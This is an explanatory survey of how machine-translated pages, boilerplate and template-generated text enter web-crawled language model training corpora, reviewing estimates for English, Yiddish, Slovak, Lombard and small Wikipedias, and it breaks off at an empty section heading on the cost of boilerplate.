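# Machine-Translated and Template Text in Language Model Training Data, and What It Does to Models

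## How web pages become training text, and what gets in with them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on data that includes machine-translated text and template text. Machine-translated text is the output of translation software. Template text covers the menus and notices that repeat across a site, pages that software fills in from a fixed form, and stock chatbot phrases left in published articles. Both get into the training data because developers copy more text from the web than anyone could read. A model then learns to produce text like the text it was trained on.

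### From a web page to a training document

A model learns most of its language and knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. It is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. "Boat" is usually one token, while a rare word like "translationese" splits into several. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. This procedure doesn't distinguish good prose from bad, so the model is trained to predict clumsy sentences and cookie notices in the same way as any other text.

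Researchers measure how badly a model predicts a text with a number called perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model gave the $i$-th token the probability $p_i$ in view of everything before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models on English web text and tested them on other English web text. The perplexity was about 29 with 100 megabytes of training data and about 15 with a gigabyte. A text with low perplexity is not necessarily well written, because bland, formulaic writing is also easy to predict.

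Most open collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a sample of the web about once a month and gives the copies away. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, and 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). A Mozilla Foundation study cited on Common Crawl's *About* page found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of this archive.

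A raw crawl is mostly code with some text inside it, so developers put it through a series of cleaning steps, or pipeline. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, describe a typical one, which they built for a public corpus of the same name:

1. In the crawl, a program follows links from page to page and saves what each site sends back.
2. In text extraction, a tool pulls the readable text out of the page's code and tries to leave the menus and footers behind.
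3. In language identification, a classifier guesses the language of each document, and the pipeline drops documents where the guess is too uncertain.
4. In deduplication, software groups documents that are nearly identical and keeps one from each group.
5. In filtering, simple rules throw out documents that look poor, for instance because the same words keep coming back or because few lines end in punctuation.

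Penedo and colleagues deduplicated before filtering, rather than last as many pipelines do, to see each filter's effect on the final corpus. They put almost 100 crawls, dating from summer 2013 to April 2024, through these steps and ended up with 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages.

Those languages have very unequal shares of the text. About 40% of the documents that Penedo and colleagues extracted were in English, and they left these out because an English corpus already existed. Among the rest, by Kunz's figures, Swedish has 35.7 billion words and Javanese 140 million, although Javanese has several times as many speakers. Researchers call Javanese a low-resource language because it has little digital text, however many people speak it. Zulu, with 72 million words, is another. Such languages have much less good text, so the same amount of bad text makes up a larger share of the total.

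### Translation software and the traces it leaves

Native text is text that someone wrote directly in a language. Machine translation is translation by software. The oldest systems used dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. Babel Fish, a free website that opened in December 1997, ran on such a system, made by Systran. Later, statistical systems looked for patterns in large collections of human translations. Google Translate started as a statistical system in 2006, using documents from the United Nations and the European Parliament. In 2016 Google moved to neural machine translation, in which a neural network translates a whole sentence at a time. The latest generation uses general-purpose language models. Yao (2025) announced in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* that Google was bringing its Gemini models to the service's text translation.

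heise online's *Google integrates AI into Translate and expands learning tool* includes one of Google's examples, the English idiom "stealing my thunder". Translated word for word, it becomes "stiehlt mir den Donner", which is not a German idiom. The newer system gives "mir die Show stehlen" (to steal the show from me), which is what a German would say.

Older machine translations remain on the web because site owners rarely retranslate a page, and archives keep the old copy even when they do. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* that people have added machine translations to the web over many years, using whatever system was available at the time. They conclude that much of this text is likely very poor by modern standards. The quality of today's translation systems is therefore a bad guide to the quality of the translations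 in a corpus.

Even a good translation differs from native text. In 1986, the linguist Martin Gellerstam compared texts written in Swedish with texts translated into Swedish from English. Some words and constructions appeared more often in the translations than in native Swedish, and others less often. He called this phenomenon translationese. According to *On the Features of Translationese* (Volansky, 2012), he did not attribute the differences to poor translation.

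Two other scholars gave the idea its classic form. Gideon Toury proposed two laws. Under the law of interference, features of the source text leave fingerprints on the translation. Under the law of growing standardization, translators pull the text towards the established norms of the language they are translating into. Mona Baker then suggested in 1993 that some traits occur in translations from any language at all. If so, one can study them by comparing translations with native text in the same language, without looking at the originals. The usual list of traits has four entries:

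- Simplification: the translation uses a smaller vocabulary and plainer constructions.
- Explicitation: the translator spells out what the original left implicit.
- Normalization: the style is more conventional, with fewer repetitions and more stock expressions.
- Interference: patterns of the source language show through. Wintner (2016), in *Translationese Between Human and Machine Translation*, gives the case of "One is", which is too common in English translated from German because German uses "Man ist" so freely.

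Baker illustrates explicitation with the sentence "The example of Truman was always present in my mind". In the Arabic translation, this became a fairly long paragraph that described Truman as "the American President Harry Truman, who succeeded Franklin Roosevelt".

Not all of this held up when researchers tested it. Volansky, whose thesis Wintner supervised, took about four million tokens of original English from the European Parliament and as many translated into English from ten languages. She then trained classifiers to tell the two apart, each using only one type of clue. Guessing would score 50%. In the results Wintner reports, a classifier using a list of 40 connecting words scored 81%, which supports explicitation ("moreover" was 17.5 times as frequent in the translations). Measures of vocabulary size scored 72 to 76%, in line with simplification. But average sentence length went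 against the theory, since the translated sentences were longer. Clues for normalization scored between 50 and 66%, and the best of them also went against the theory. However, parliamentary speech is a poor place to look for normalization because it has few contractions or repetitions.

The interference features did best by a wide margin. Sequences of three parts of speech, such as a modal verb followed by "be" and a participle, were enough for 98% accuracy. Some of that lead may come from how the clues were grouped. One of the strongest in the interference group was that native English opens sentences with "But" far more often, which Wintner concedes is really a matter of translators' conventional style. Still, an experiment by Moshe Koppel and Noam Ordan, cited by Volansky, also points to interference. A classifier trained to spot translations from Finnish was only 56% accurate on translations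 from Italian or Spanish, and it should have done better if translationese were mainly universal. Volansky avoids the word "universal" for this reason, and Koppel and Ordan speak of dialects of translationese.

These studies dealt with human translators, but software leaves similar and often stronger traces. According to Kunz's summary of the research, statistical and early neural systems often followed the structure of the source closely, and machine translation has a poorer vocabulary than native text and less varied sentences than human translation. Language models translate more fluently and less literally, but their output is still detectably different from native text. Human correction does not remove these differences, even when the result is accurate. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared human translations with human-corrected machine translations in five translation directions.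 The corrected machine translations were simpler, more conventional and closer to the source language, even though earlier work had rated such texts as good as human translations or better.

### Three kinds of template text

Boilerplate is text that repeats across a site's pages, such as menus, footers and cookie notices ("We use cookies to improve your experience"). It surrounds an article that a person may well have written.

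Software creates template-generated pages by inserting names and numbers from a database into a fixed set of sentences, such as "There are 14 plumbers in Ludlow. Their average rating is 4.2 stars." The next page has the same sentences with a different town and different numbers, and a single site can hold many thousands of these pages.

Leftover assistant text is newer. It consists of stock chatbot phrases that someone pasted into a page along with the rest of an answer, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot give medical advice" in the middle of a health article. The phrase is short and harmless, but it is a sign that a chatbot may also have written the text around it.

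### One page on its way into a corpus

Suppose a website publishes an English article called "Six ways to win respect at work". One tip is "Don't let a colleague steal your thunder." The page has a menu above the article (Home, Careers, Lifestyle, Contact) and a cookie notice below it. To draw more visitors and so earn more from advertising, the owner installs a translation plug-in that publishes copies of the page in thirty languages.

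The crawler finds the English page, follows its links to the other versions and saves all thirty-one. Thompson and colleagues suspect that such links make Common Crawl more likely to find a translation of a page it already has than an unrelated new page. Text extraction then removes the menu but leaves in the cookie notice, which the page's code marks as an ordinary paragraph. Language identification correctly labels the German copy as German and the Javanese copy as Javanese, but it doesn't check whether a person or a machine wrote them. Deduplication removes none of the versions, because a pipeline like that of Penedo and colleagues looks for copies only within one language, and each language has just one copy of this article. The text also passes the filters, because its sentences are of normal length and end in full stops.

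If the plug-in used an older translation system, the German document in the corpus might read like this:

> Sechs Wege, Respekt bei der Arbeit zu gewinnen. Lassen Sie einen Kollegen nicht Ihren Donner stehlen. Wir verwenden Cookies, um Ihre Erfahrung zu verbessern.

A German reader would notice immediately that something is wrong with the thunder. But the three sentences are unlabeled in the pretraining data, and the training software treats them just like a page from a good German novel.

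This hardly matters in German, because there is so much other text, but the plug-in also made a Javanese copy. At the word counts above, an article of a given length makes up about 255 times as large a share of the Javanese corpus as of the Swedish one.

Thompson and colleagues searched the web for the origin of 100 English sentences of conversation or opinion that also existed in many other languages. The vast majority came from articles that took little expertise or effort to write, on subjects like tips for new boat owners or deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation, so they inferred that such articles start out in English and are then translated into other languages. They guess that the motive is advertising money, which is plausible, but 100 sentences from a single category is a small sample. They got some support from the makers of ParaCrawl, a collection of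 translated web text, who told them that simple rules that filter out common translation plug-ins remove most of what ParaCrawl collects in low-resource languages covered by popular translation systems.

### Text that slips in and text that developers add

Developers add some machine-translated text to training data on purpose. When a language has too little native text for pretraining, they often translate English documents into it. They also translate instruction data, the examples of requests and good answers used to turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, because few languages have large native collections. Some text is translated into English instead. Kunz's experiments, for example, use FineTranslations, a corpus of web documents that the Gemma 3 model translated into English from many languages.

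People often confuse translations that developers add to training data on purpose with those that a web crawl picks up, and the difference matters for reading the evidence. A developer who makes the translations knows the source text, the translation system and the date, and can choose good material or leave the translations out. Crawled translations have no label, come from both old and new systems, and are based on whatever text site owners chose to publish in many languages.

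Most controlled experiments use text translated deliberately for training, since a researcher can then train two models that differ only in whether their text is native or translated. Kunz cites 2024 work by Doshi and colleagues in which adding text translated from English improved models for Indian languages. Doshi and colleagues also found that models trained on text translated into English judged grammar worse than models trained on native English. Neither finding transfers directly to the poor machine translations found on web pages. Experiments with clean translations from a recent model probably understate the harm that output from old translation plug-ins does. Kunz describes her own set-up as an upper bound on how well a model trained on translations can do, because software translates into English better than into smaller languages. Likewise, the poor quality of translations on the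 web is not a reason for a developer to avoid translating good books with a good system.

How much of the web's text comes from translation software and templates, and in which languages? Can anyone find it among billions of documents? Does training on it change a model's grammar, its knowledge, what it refuses to do, or the values it expresses?

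## How much of the web is machine-translated

Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole web, because machine-translated pages rarely carry a label. The best evidence comes from one very large study of sentences that appear in several languages, and from a few audits of individual languages. They suggest that machine translation makes up a fairly small part of the English web but a large part of the web in some smaller languages, perhaps a third or more for Yiddish. The most commonly quoted figure, 57%, comes from the large study and is not a share of the web.

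### Sentences that turn up in many languages

Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that other researchers had mined from Common Crawl. Those researchers used LASER, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, whatever language they are in. They then paired sentences from different languages that had similar numbers and treated them as translations of each other.

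A list of pairs doesn't directly show how many languages a sentence appears in, so Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs into groups. They went through the list from the best match to the worst. If neither sentence was in a group, the pair started a new one. If only one was in a group, the other joined it, and if both were, they skipped the pair. For example, "hello" and "hola" form a group, and the Portuguese "olá" joins it when the pair "hello" and "olá" comes up. They then kept one sentence per language in each group, since the extra ones mostly differed in punctuation or capital letters. The result was 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups.

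The number of languages in a group is its multi-way parallelism. A hotel website in German and English produces groups of two. The article on winning respect at work, which has thirty translated copies, would produce groups of thirty-one if the software matched every version.

To test whether software wrote the translations in the larger groups, Thompson and colleagues estimated translation quality with CometQE, a model trained on people's ratings of translations. It scores a translation against the source sentence without a correct version for comparison, so they could run it on samples of a million sentence pairs for each pair of languages. The average score was 74.5 for sentences that existed in two languages, 72.7 for three or four, 70.4 for five to seven and 68.3 for eight or more. Scores fell as the number of languages increased in all eight translation directions they tried, by 3.3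 points (Japanese to English) to 8.8 points (Chinese to English). They also fell when the sentences were of similar length.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that software made most of the translations that exist in many languages. That is very plausible, since few site owners would pay translators to put tips for boat owners into a dozen languages. However, a low score only shows that a translation is poor or that two sentences don't match well, and large groups could score lower for reasons other than machine translation. For example, French and German translations of an English original won't follow each other closely. This can't explain much of the drop, because scores fell slightly more between English and German than between French and German. The way the groups grow is harder to rule out as a cause. A sentence joins a group by matching a single member, so two sentences in a large group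 may be linked only through a chain of others, with a small shift in meaning at each step. Thompson and colleagues don't report a test for this.

In languages with little data, most translated text consists of sentences that exist in many languages, which is the kind that scored worst. A translated sentence in the ten languages with the least data exists in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data.

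English sentences in larger groups also differ in length, predictability and topic. Sentences in groups of two average about 104 characters, and those in groups of eight or more average about 60. Sentences in the larger groups are easier for a language model to predict, even at the same length. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into 20 topics, and the share labeled "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% in groups of two to 40.1% in groups of eight or more. Business and finance fell from 10.6% to 6.6%, and news from 12.2% to 9.5%.

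The shift in topics may be smaller than it looks. "Conversation and opinion" is a broad category, which under the linguists' instructions includes a line from a story about a warrior called Aiden. The linguists probably put short sentences without context there more often than long ones, and sentences in the large groups are shorter. But most of the sentences that Thompson and colleagues traced came from low-effort advice articles, so some of the shift is probably real.

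### Where the 57% comes from

Thompson and colleagues report the size of their corpus as follows:

| Languages in the group | Groups (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9% |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7% |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7% |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7% |
| Total | 2,188 | 6,379 | 100% |

The last three groups contain 1,895 + 1,004 + 745 = 3,644 million of the corpus's 6,379 million sentences, so 57.1% of the sentences exist in three or more languages.

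People often repeat this as "57% of the web is machine-translated", which is wrong partly because the corpus includes only sentences with at least one translation. Most of the web is outside it. In the same crawls, only 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of distinct French sentences had a translation in any other language. Many of those English sentences are surely originals, so the share produced by machine translation should be below 9.4%.

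The 57% figure also counts every sentence that exists in three or more languages, which is only a proxy for machine translation. A group of matching sentences usually includes the original. If each of the 820 million groups with three or more languages has one original, that leaves 2,824 million translations, or 44% of the corpus. But software also produced some of the translations in groups of two. If it produced every translation in groups of all sizes, machine translations would make up 66% of the corpus. So even within the corpus, the true share could be above or below 57%.

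For small languages, the more important number is the share of all sentences that have a translation. Thompson and colleagues could calculate it only for the 54 languages with the most data, because nobody had published the total number of sentences for the other 36. They conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web content in lower-resource languages. For the smallest languages, the evidence is indirect because no one has counted the untranslated text. It shows only that most of the translated text belongs to large groups of translations.

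### Which way the errors push

Some errors make the web look more machine-translated than it is. Common Crawl probably holds a larger share of translations than the web does because language versions of a page link to each other, although combining 32 crawls should reduce this bias. People also translate some texts into many languages by hand. The share of religious sentences rises from 3.4% in groups of two to 5.4% in groups of eight or more, which human translations of the Bible may partly explain. The matching software also counts stock phrases such as "See you tomorrow" as translations, even when people wrote them independently in different languages. It rates machine translations as closer matches than human ones, so it is more likely to find them.

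Other errors push the estimate down. A translation counts only if the crawler saved another version of the same sentence and the software matched the two. LASER misses more matches in low-resource languages, where machine translation seems to be most common. The fast search that made the matching feasible misses some too. If a German shop machine-translates its pages only into English, each sentence and its translation form a group of two, which the 57.1% leaves out. Mistakes in identifying languages can push the estimate either way.

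The data is also old. The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots and before translation by general-purpose language models, but Thompson and colleagues didn't know of a newer public corpus that would allow the same analysis. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month and has over a billion monthly users, according to company figures in Colliander (2026), *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (AI translates a trillion words a month). Most of those words probably never appear on a public page, so the figure doesn't show how much of the web is machine-translated. The number of languages it supports is more informative. Thompson and colleagues expected their findings to hold only where translation software was available, and their study covered 90 languages. Google Translate now supports nearly 250, so the problem may have spread to languages that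 it couldn't have reached in 2020.

Nobody has measured how large these errors are, so it isn't possible to correct for them. The machine-translated share has probably grown since 2020, because translation has become better and easier to automate. But it may not have, because a content farm can now ask a chatbot for an article in Slovak instead of translating an English one, which adds machine-written text to the web without adding translations.

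### Finding translated sites by their addresses

An audit of one language can get closer to the true share of machine-translated pages because researchers can look at every page in a corpus, including those without a translation. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (*MAMELOSHNLM*, 2026) did this for Yiddish, which has roughly a million speakers. They were building a Yiddish language model and wanted to know whether they could use mC4, a corpus of filtered Common Crawl text in 101 languages. The Yiddish part of mC4 has 143,708 pages from 7,621 sites.

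They found the machine-translated pages mainly from their web addresses. A site that publishes itself in dozens of languages usually puts a language code in each address. The Yiddish code, "yi", may come before the site's name, as in yi.itsmygame.org, after it, as in a path containing "/yi/", or in a setting at the end of the address.

A language code in a site's address doesn't prove that the site is machine-translated, however. The Yiddish edition of the *Forward*, a newspaper with native Yiddish writers, has one too (yiddish.forward.com). Katz and colleagues therefore sampled 50 suspected sites and 50 native ones, and counted each site's language editions in a Common Crawl index from around the time mC4 was built. The suspected sites had 25 editions on average and the native ones fewer than one, since a site without language codes counts as zero.

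This check can still give the wrong result for a government portal that has good reasons to publish in many languages, so they also inspected several hundred sites by hand. The suspected sites were mostly gambling, gaming, pornography and content-farm sites. Yiddish is unusually easy to judge because most of its native speakers today belong to Hasidic and other strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, and it is very unlikely that anyone would write a public casino page in Yiddish, either from within those communities or for them.

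They also had to deal with Hebrew, which uses the same script. A classifier that they trained to tell the two languages apart agreed with the language code in the address on 99.6% of the 50,030 pages where they could compare them. The final count was:

- 60,587 pages (42.2%) from known Yiddish sources
- 42,765 pages (29.8%) that software had apparently translated
- 31,485 pages (21.9%) in Hebrew
- 8,871 pages (6.2%) that they couldn't assign, such as very short fragments and small sites that nobody had cataloged

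Vocabulary provides independent evidence for the result, because Katz and colleagues hadn't used it to sort these pages. Yiddish has many words of Hebrew and Aramaic origin, and these made up 10.2% of the content words on native pages but only 3.6% on the suspected translations.

They call 29.8% a lower bound because some of the unassigned pages may also be translations. The figure also understates how much of the available Yiddish is machine-translated, because more than a fifth of the "Yiddish" pages aren't in Yiddish. Without those pages, translations make up 38% of the total, or 46% if all the unassigned pages are translations. Across the known sources and the suspected translations, there are about seven machine-translated pages for every ten native ones.

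### Slovak, Lombard and English

The situation is much better in Slovak, which has five million speakers and a lot of native text online. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined the 26.5 million Slovak documents in Penedo and colleagues' FineWeb2 corpus. They gave a language model search tools and told it to look for systematic defects, without saying which ones to expect. For each defect, the model had to write a simple rule that identified the affected documents. A native speaker then judged a sample without knowing which rule had selected each text.

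In one run, the model found hundreds of seemingly unrelated sites whose addresses began with "slo.", such as slo.istanbulmedicine.com. They all had the same kind of articles, mostly about health and lifestyle, and their addresses contained Russian words in Latin letters. According to the model's analysis, someone had translated one set of Russian articles into Slovak and probably into many other languages. These sites account for 73,835 documents, or 0.28% of the corpus.

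But they account for 3.22% of the words, because the average article is about 5,000 words long and the average document in the corpus has 438. Counting documents can therefore understate how much of this text a model is trained on by a factor of more than ten. Katz and colleagues counted pages, so the share of words in their Yiddish data could be much higher or lower than 29.8%.

The native speaker found only one of 14 documents from these sites defective, about the same rate as in a random sample. The articles could still have been translations, because the speaker was judging whether the text was useful Slovak. The instructions counted "a decent translation" as good text and awkward machine translation as noisy but usable. The share of text that is machine-translated can therefore differ from the share that is bad, although 14 documents are too few to support strong conclusions about quality.

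A further run with a stronger model found 903,273 documents on foreign sites with a Slovak version at an address starting with "sk." That would be another 3.4% of the corpus. The model described them as machine-translated, but no one has checked them, and some may come from companies that paid for a proper translation. Matching on that prefix would also miss sites that put the language code after their name. The largest defect in the audit, a content farm with 5.3% of the documents, is not evidence of machine translation because its pages are stitched together from scraped fragments.

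Part of the difference between Slovak and Yiddish must come from the corpora. Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb2 differently from mC4, and the two audits used different rules for addresses. Still, the gap between 0.28% or even 3.7% and 29.8% is very wide, and it fits what Thompson and colleagues found. Slovak has far more native pages, so translated pages make up a smaller share.

For some languages, noise, mislabeled text and boilerplate are bigger problems than machine translation. Lombard is an endangered language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland with about 3.5 million speakers. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) had a native speaker label 100 random examples from each Lombard corpus they could find. In the sample from HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual web corpus with 1.6 million Lombard entries, only 12% was correct Lombard, so the true share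 could be about 7 to 20%. Nearly all the rest was noise or in other languages, often relatives such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. In the sample from another corpus, CulturaX, 7% was usable and the other 93% was boilerplate, nearly all of it from Wikipedia articles written by bots.

Signoroni and Rychlý took their method from the best-known audit of this kind, *Quality at a Glance* by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues (2022). According to Signoroni and Rychlý, Kreutzer's team checked 205 corpora from five large public datasets by hand, using 100 random examples from each. Corpora for low-resource languages were the worst, and some had little usable text or were in the wrong language. Kreutzer's team found that 12% of the English–Lombard translations in WikiMatrix, a collection of matching sentences from Wikipedia, were correct. Signoroni and Rychlý got 25% for the same collection. The difference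 gives some idea of how much such results depend on the sample and the person labeling it.

These audits didn't measure machine translation, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of it. Their labels cover text that is correct, too short, boilerplate, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all, and an accurate machine translation counts as correct. The results are useful mainly as a warning about percentages. If most of a corpus is in the wrong language, machine translations can be a small share of the whole corpus but a large share of the text in the right language.

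English corpora also contain some machine translation, and not all of it comes from content farms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that the largest single source of text in C4, the English counterpart of mC4, was Google's patent site. Some of the patents came from countries like Japan, where inventors file in their own language, and their English text was machine-translated. Patents take far more expertise to write than content-farm articles, so machine-translated text doesn't always come from poor originals.

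### Wikipedia in small languages

Wikipedia matters more than its size suggests because developers of language models often repeat it several times in the training data, considering it high-quality text. Some also use it to train the classifiers that sort a web crawl by language. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that sorted Common Crawl for the CCNet corpus. If a language's Wikipedia is full of broken translations, such a classifier can learn to recognize the broken version as that language.

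Wikipedia has editions in over 340 languages, and volunteers in the smaller ones often start from a translation. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reported that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know their editions well, but their estimates are not based on counts.

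The clearest case is Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. Only one or two Greenlanders contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades, and people who didn't speak the language wrote much of the rest with translation software. Eurac Research's *Greenland* recounts that Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. They contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd statements. Wikimedia's language committee eventually accepted a proposal to close the edition. In Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee blames early experimental translators for Greenlandic and, later, tools like Google Translate for text that was often nonsense and could misrepresent the language. Closing the site stops new articles but doesn't remove copies already in training data.

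The only actual count comes from a small sample. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) compared how 20 Wikipedia editions describe the same 150 concepts, such as democracy, karma and DNA. Of the 889 articles whose origin Chen checked, bots and Wikipedia's own translation tool together accounted for 13.3%. In Swahili, the share was 41.5% (44 of 106). Editors can correct a text before publishing it with the translation tool, so articles made this way aren't necessarily raw machine translations. The 150 concepts are also prominent topics that editors are likely to care about, and the share may be different for more obscure ones.

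The rest of the translated text on Wikipedia is difficult to count. Tatariya and colleagues cleaned all the non-English editions the way developers clean web pages. One step removed characters from scripts that the language doesn't use. It exposed articles like the Assamese one on Alexander Fleming, which was still mostly in English, a typical result of using translation tools carelessly. But this step only exposes a translation when it has visibly failed and the two languages use different scripts. Tatariya and colleagues think human readers are still needed to find translated text, particularly in low-resource languages.

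Large editions also contain translations. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes an Italian contributor with 57 articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. The contributor had noted that they were translations from French. Translating between editions is common, and most of it causes no alarm. But in March 2026, 404 Media reported that editors had restricted a number of contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations added errors. Holwerda (2026), a professional translator for over 15 years, quotes the report in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* and isn't surprised by it. Such errors are harder to spot than nonsense in Greenlandic, because the sentences around them can be fluent.

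Researchers also publish machine-translated text, such as the FineTranslations corpus that Kunz used. Katz and colleagues took three of the tests for their Yiddish model from Aya, a machine-translated collection, because no native tests of that kind existed. Developers can leave such collections out of their training data, but if someone copies the text to an ordinary website, the next crawl can pick it up unlabeled.

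### The estimates side by side

The percentages below have different denominators, so it makes no sense to average them or to rank the languages by them.

| Corpus | Date of the text | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a translation, 90 languages | 2017–2020 | Thompson and colleagues: sentence exists in three or more languages | 57.1% of translated sentences (a proxy, and not a share of the web) |
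| All English sentences in the same crawls | 2017–2020 | Thompson and colleagues: any translation found, by a person or a machine | 9.4%, including originals |
| All French sentences in the same crawls | 2017–2020 | Thompson and colleagues: any translation found, by a person or a machine | 17.5%, including originals |
| Yiddish part of mC4 | Corpus from about 2021, audit from 2026 | Katz and colleagues: language codes in addresses, number of editions, manual checks | At least 29.8% of pages |
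| Slovak part of FineWeb2 | 2013–2024 | Šuppa and colleagues: addresses starting with "slo." | 0.28% of documents, 3.22% of words |
| Slovak part of FineWeb2 | 2013–2024 | Šuppa and colleagues: foreign sites with addresses starting with "sk." | 3.4% of documents, unchecked |
| Wikipedia articles on selected concepts | Study from 2026 | Chen: made by a bot or with the translation tool | 13.3% of 889 articles; Swahili 41.5% of 106 |
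| Four African-language Wikipedias | 2025 | MIT Technology Review: volunteers' estimates | 40–60% of articles |

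## Template text: how much there is and what it does to models

Nearly half of the text on ordinary English web pages is boilerplate. Cleaning removes most of it, but a few percent of the lines in a published corpus still come from menus, adverts and legal notices. Template-generated pages are harder to count. Near-copies, many made from templates, make up about 3% of the documents in one widely used English corpus. Bots wrote most of the articles in some smaller Wikipedia editions.

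Template text takes up training that could have gone to better text. It also leads models to copy sentences word for word and leaves some of them with tokens they can't handle. But repeated patterns within documents seem to be part of why models can learn from examples in a prompt, and text that repeats thousands of times can do less harm to a model's knowledge than text that appears only once.

### How much boilerplate there is

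The best estimate of how much template text there is comes from *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small language model to clean 18 million English pages from Common Crawl. The model first removes everything outside the main content, such as navigation, sidebars and footers, then keeps, edits, rewrites or deletes what remains. This produced 7.44 billion tokens of text. Skipping the first step and leaving the rest unchanged produced 14.10 billion. The difference, 6.66 billion tokens, is about 47% of the longer version.

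This figure is rough. Yu and colleagues deduplicated both versions, which probably removed some repeated menus from the longer one, so the share on the original pages could be higher. But the first step also removes text that doesn't repeat, such as a one-off advertisement.

Extraction tools also differ in what they keep as main content. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compares three common tools, each followed by the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one tool, 61% passed with only one. Whether a page enters the corpus can apparently depend on whether the tool leaves in a menu or cuts out a paragraph.

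Some boilerplate gets past all of them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an English web corpus, mentions navigation menus, calls to action and social media counters ("3 likes") that remained after extraction. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, counted such lines in FineWeb, an English corpus that had already gone through extraction, filtering and deduplication. They had GPT-4o mini label all 328,472 lines in a sample of 20,000 documents. After some manual corrections, 86% of the lines were clean. The rest fell into eight groups:

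| Kind of line | Share of all lines |
|---|---|
| Formatting problems, style and errors | 4.00% |
| Bibliographic references | 2.67% |
| Promotion and spam | 2.23% |
| Contact details | 1.19% |
| Navigation and interface | 1.01% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 1.00% |
| Legal and administrative text | 0.91% |
| Offensive content | 0.74% |

Navigation and legal text make up 1.9% of the lines, or 5.3% with promotion and contact details. The share of words is probably lower, because a menu entry is usually shorter than a line of an article. The labels are only fairly reliable. When two people checked 726 lines, their agreement with the model on which ones were clean averaged 0.73, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

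### How many pages come from templates

A single template-generated page can look like normal prose, so researchers usually look for near-copies. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, did this for C4, the English corpus with the machine-translated patents. They treated two documents as near-copies if changing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn one into the other. By this standard, 3.04% of the documents, or about 11 million out of 360 million, had a near-copy in the corpus. Most groups of near-copies were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 documents, and the largest had 250,933.

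Much of this text was computer-generated. In one pair, both pages advertise "affordable and convenient holiday flights" in the same words, but the route is Halifax to Basel on one and Maui to Dubrovnik on the other. The months and the number of weekly flights also differ.

The 3.04% differs from the share of template-generated pages, though. It includes ordinary articles that several sites republished. It misses template pages with so much inserted text that they no longer resemble each other, and pages for which the crawler saved no others from the same template. A simpler round of deduplication had also removed many repeated passages when C4 was built, so Lee and colleagues counted only what remained.

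On the English Wikipedia, the same method found near-copies for only 0.39% of articles, mostly automatically generated pages such as sports results. Template text is much more common in some other editions. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is one of the largest, with about six million articles. A program called Lsjbot wrote the great majority of them by putting data about species and places into fixed sentences, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how much Cebuano a model can learn from them. The bot-written Lombard articles in CulturaX pose the same problem.

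### Leftover assistant text

None of these counts covers leftover assistant text. C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, before ChatGPT existed, and the groups that Henriksson and colleagues used don't separate chatbot phrases from other text.

A search of a newer crawl for "As an AI language model" would be easy to run but hard to interpret. It would include news articles and forum posts that quote the phrase, and miss chatbot answers that never contained it or that someone edited to remove it. The count would therefore show how often people paste chatbot answers carelessly, which could be a tiny fraction of how often they paste them.

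Leftover assistant text may help explain why some models introduce themselves as another company's chatbot. Users noticed this in December 2024 with DeepSeek-V3, which sometimes called itself ChatGPT. In pretraining, a model learns what usually follows a question like "Which AI are you?", and on web pages from 2023 and 2024 the most common answer was probably ChatGPT. But developers also deliberately train models on other chatbots' answers, which would have the same effect. DeepSeek-V3 had further training after pretraining, so we can't tell from its behavior which stage was responsible. A researcher could find out by pretraining two models on the same corpus, with the stock phrases removed for one of them, and asking both what they are.

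### What boilerplate costs in training

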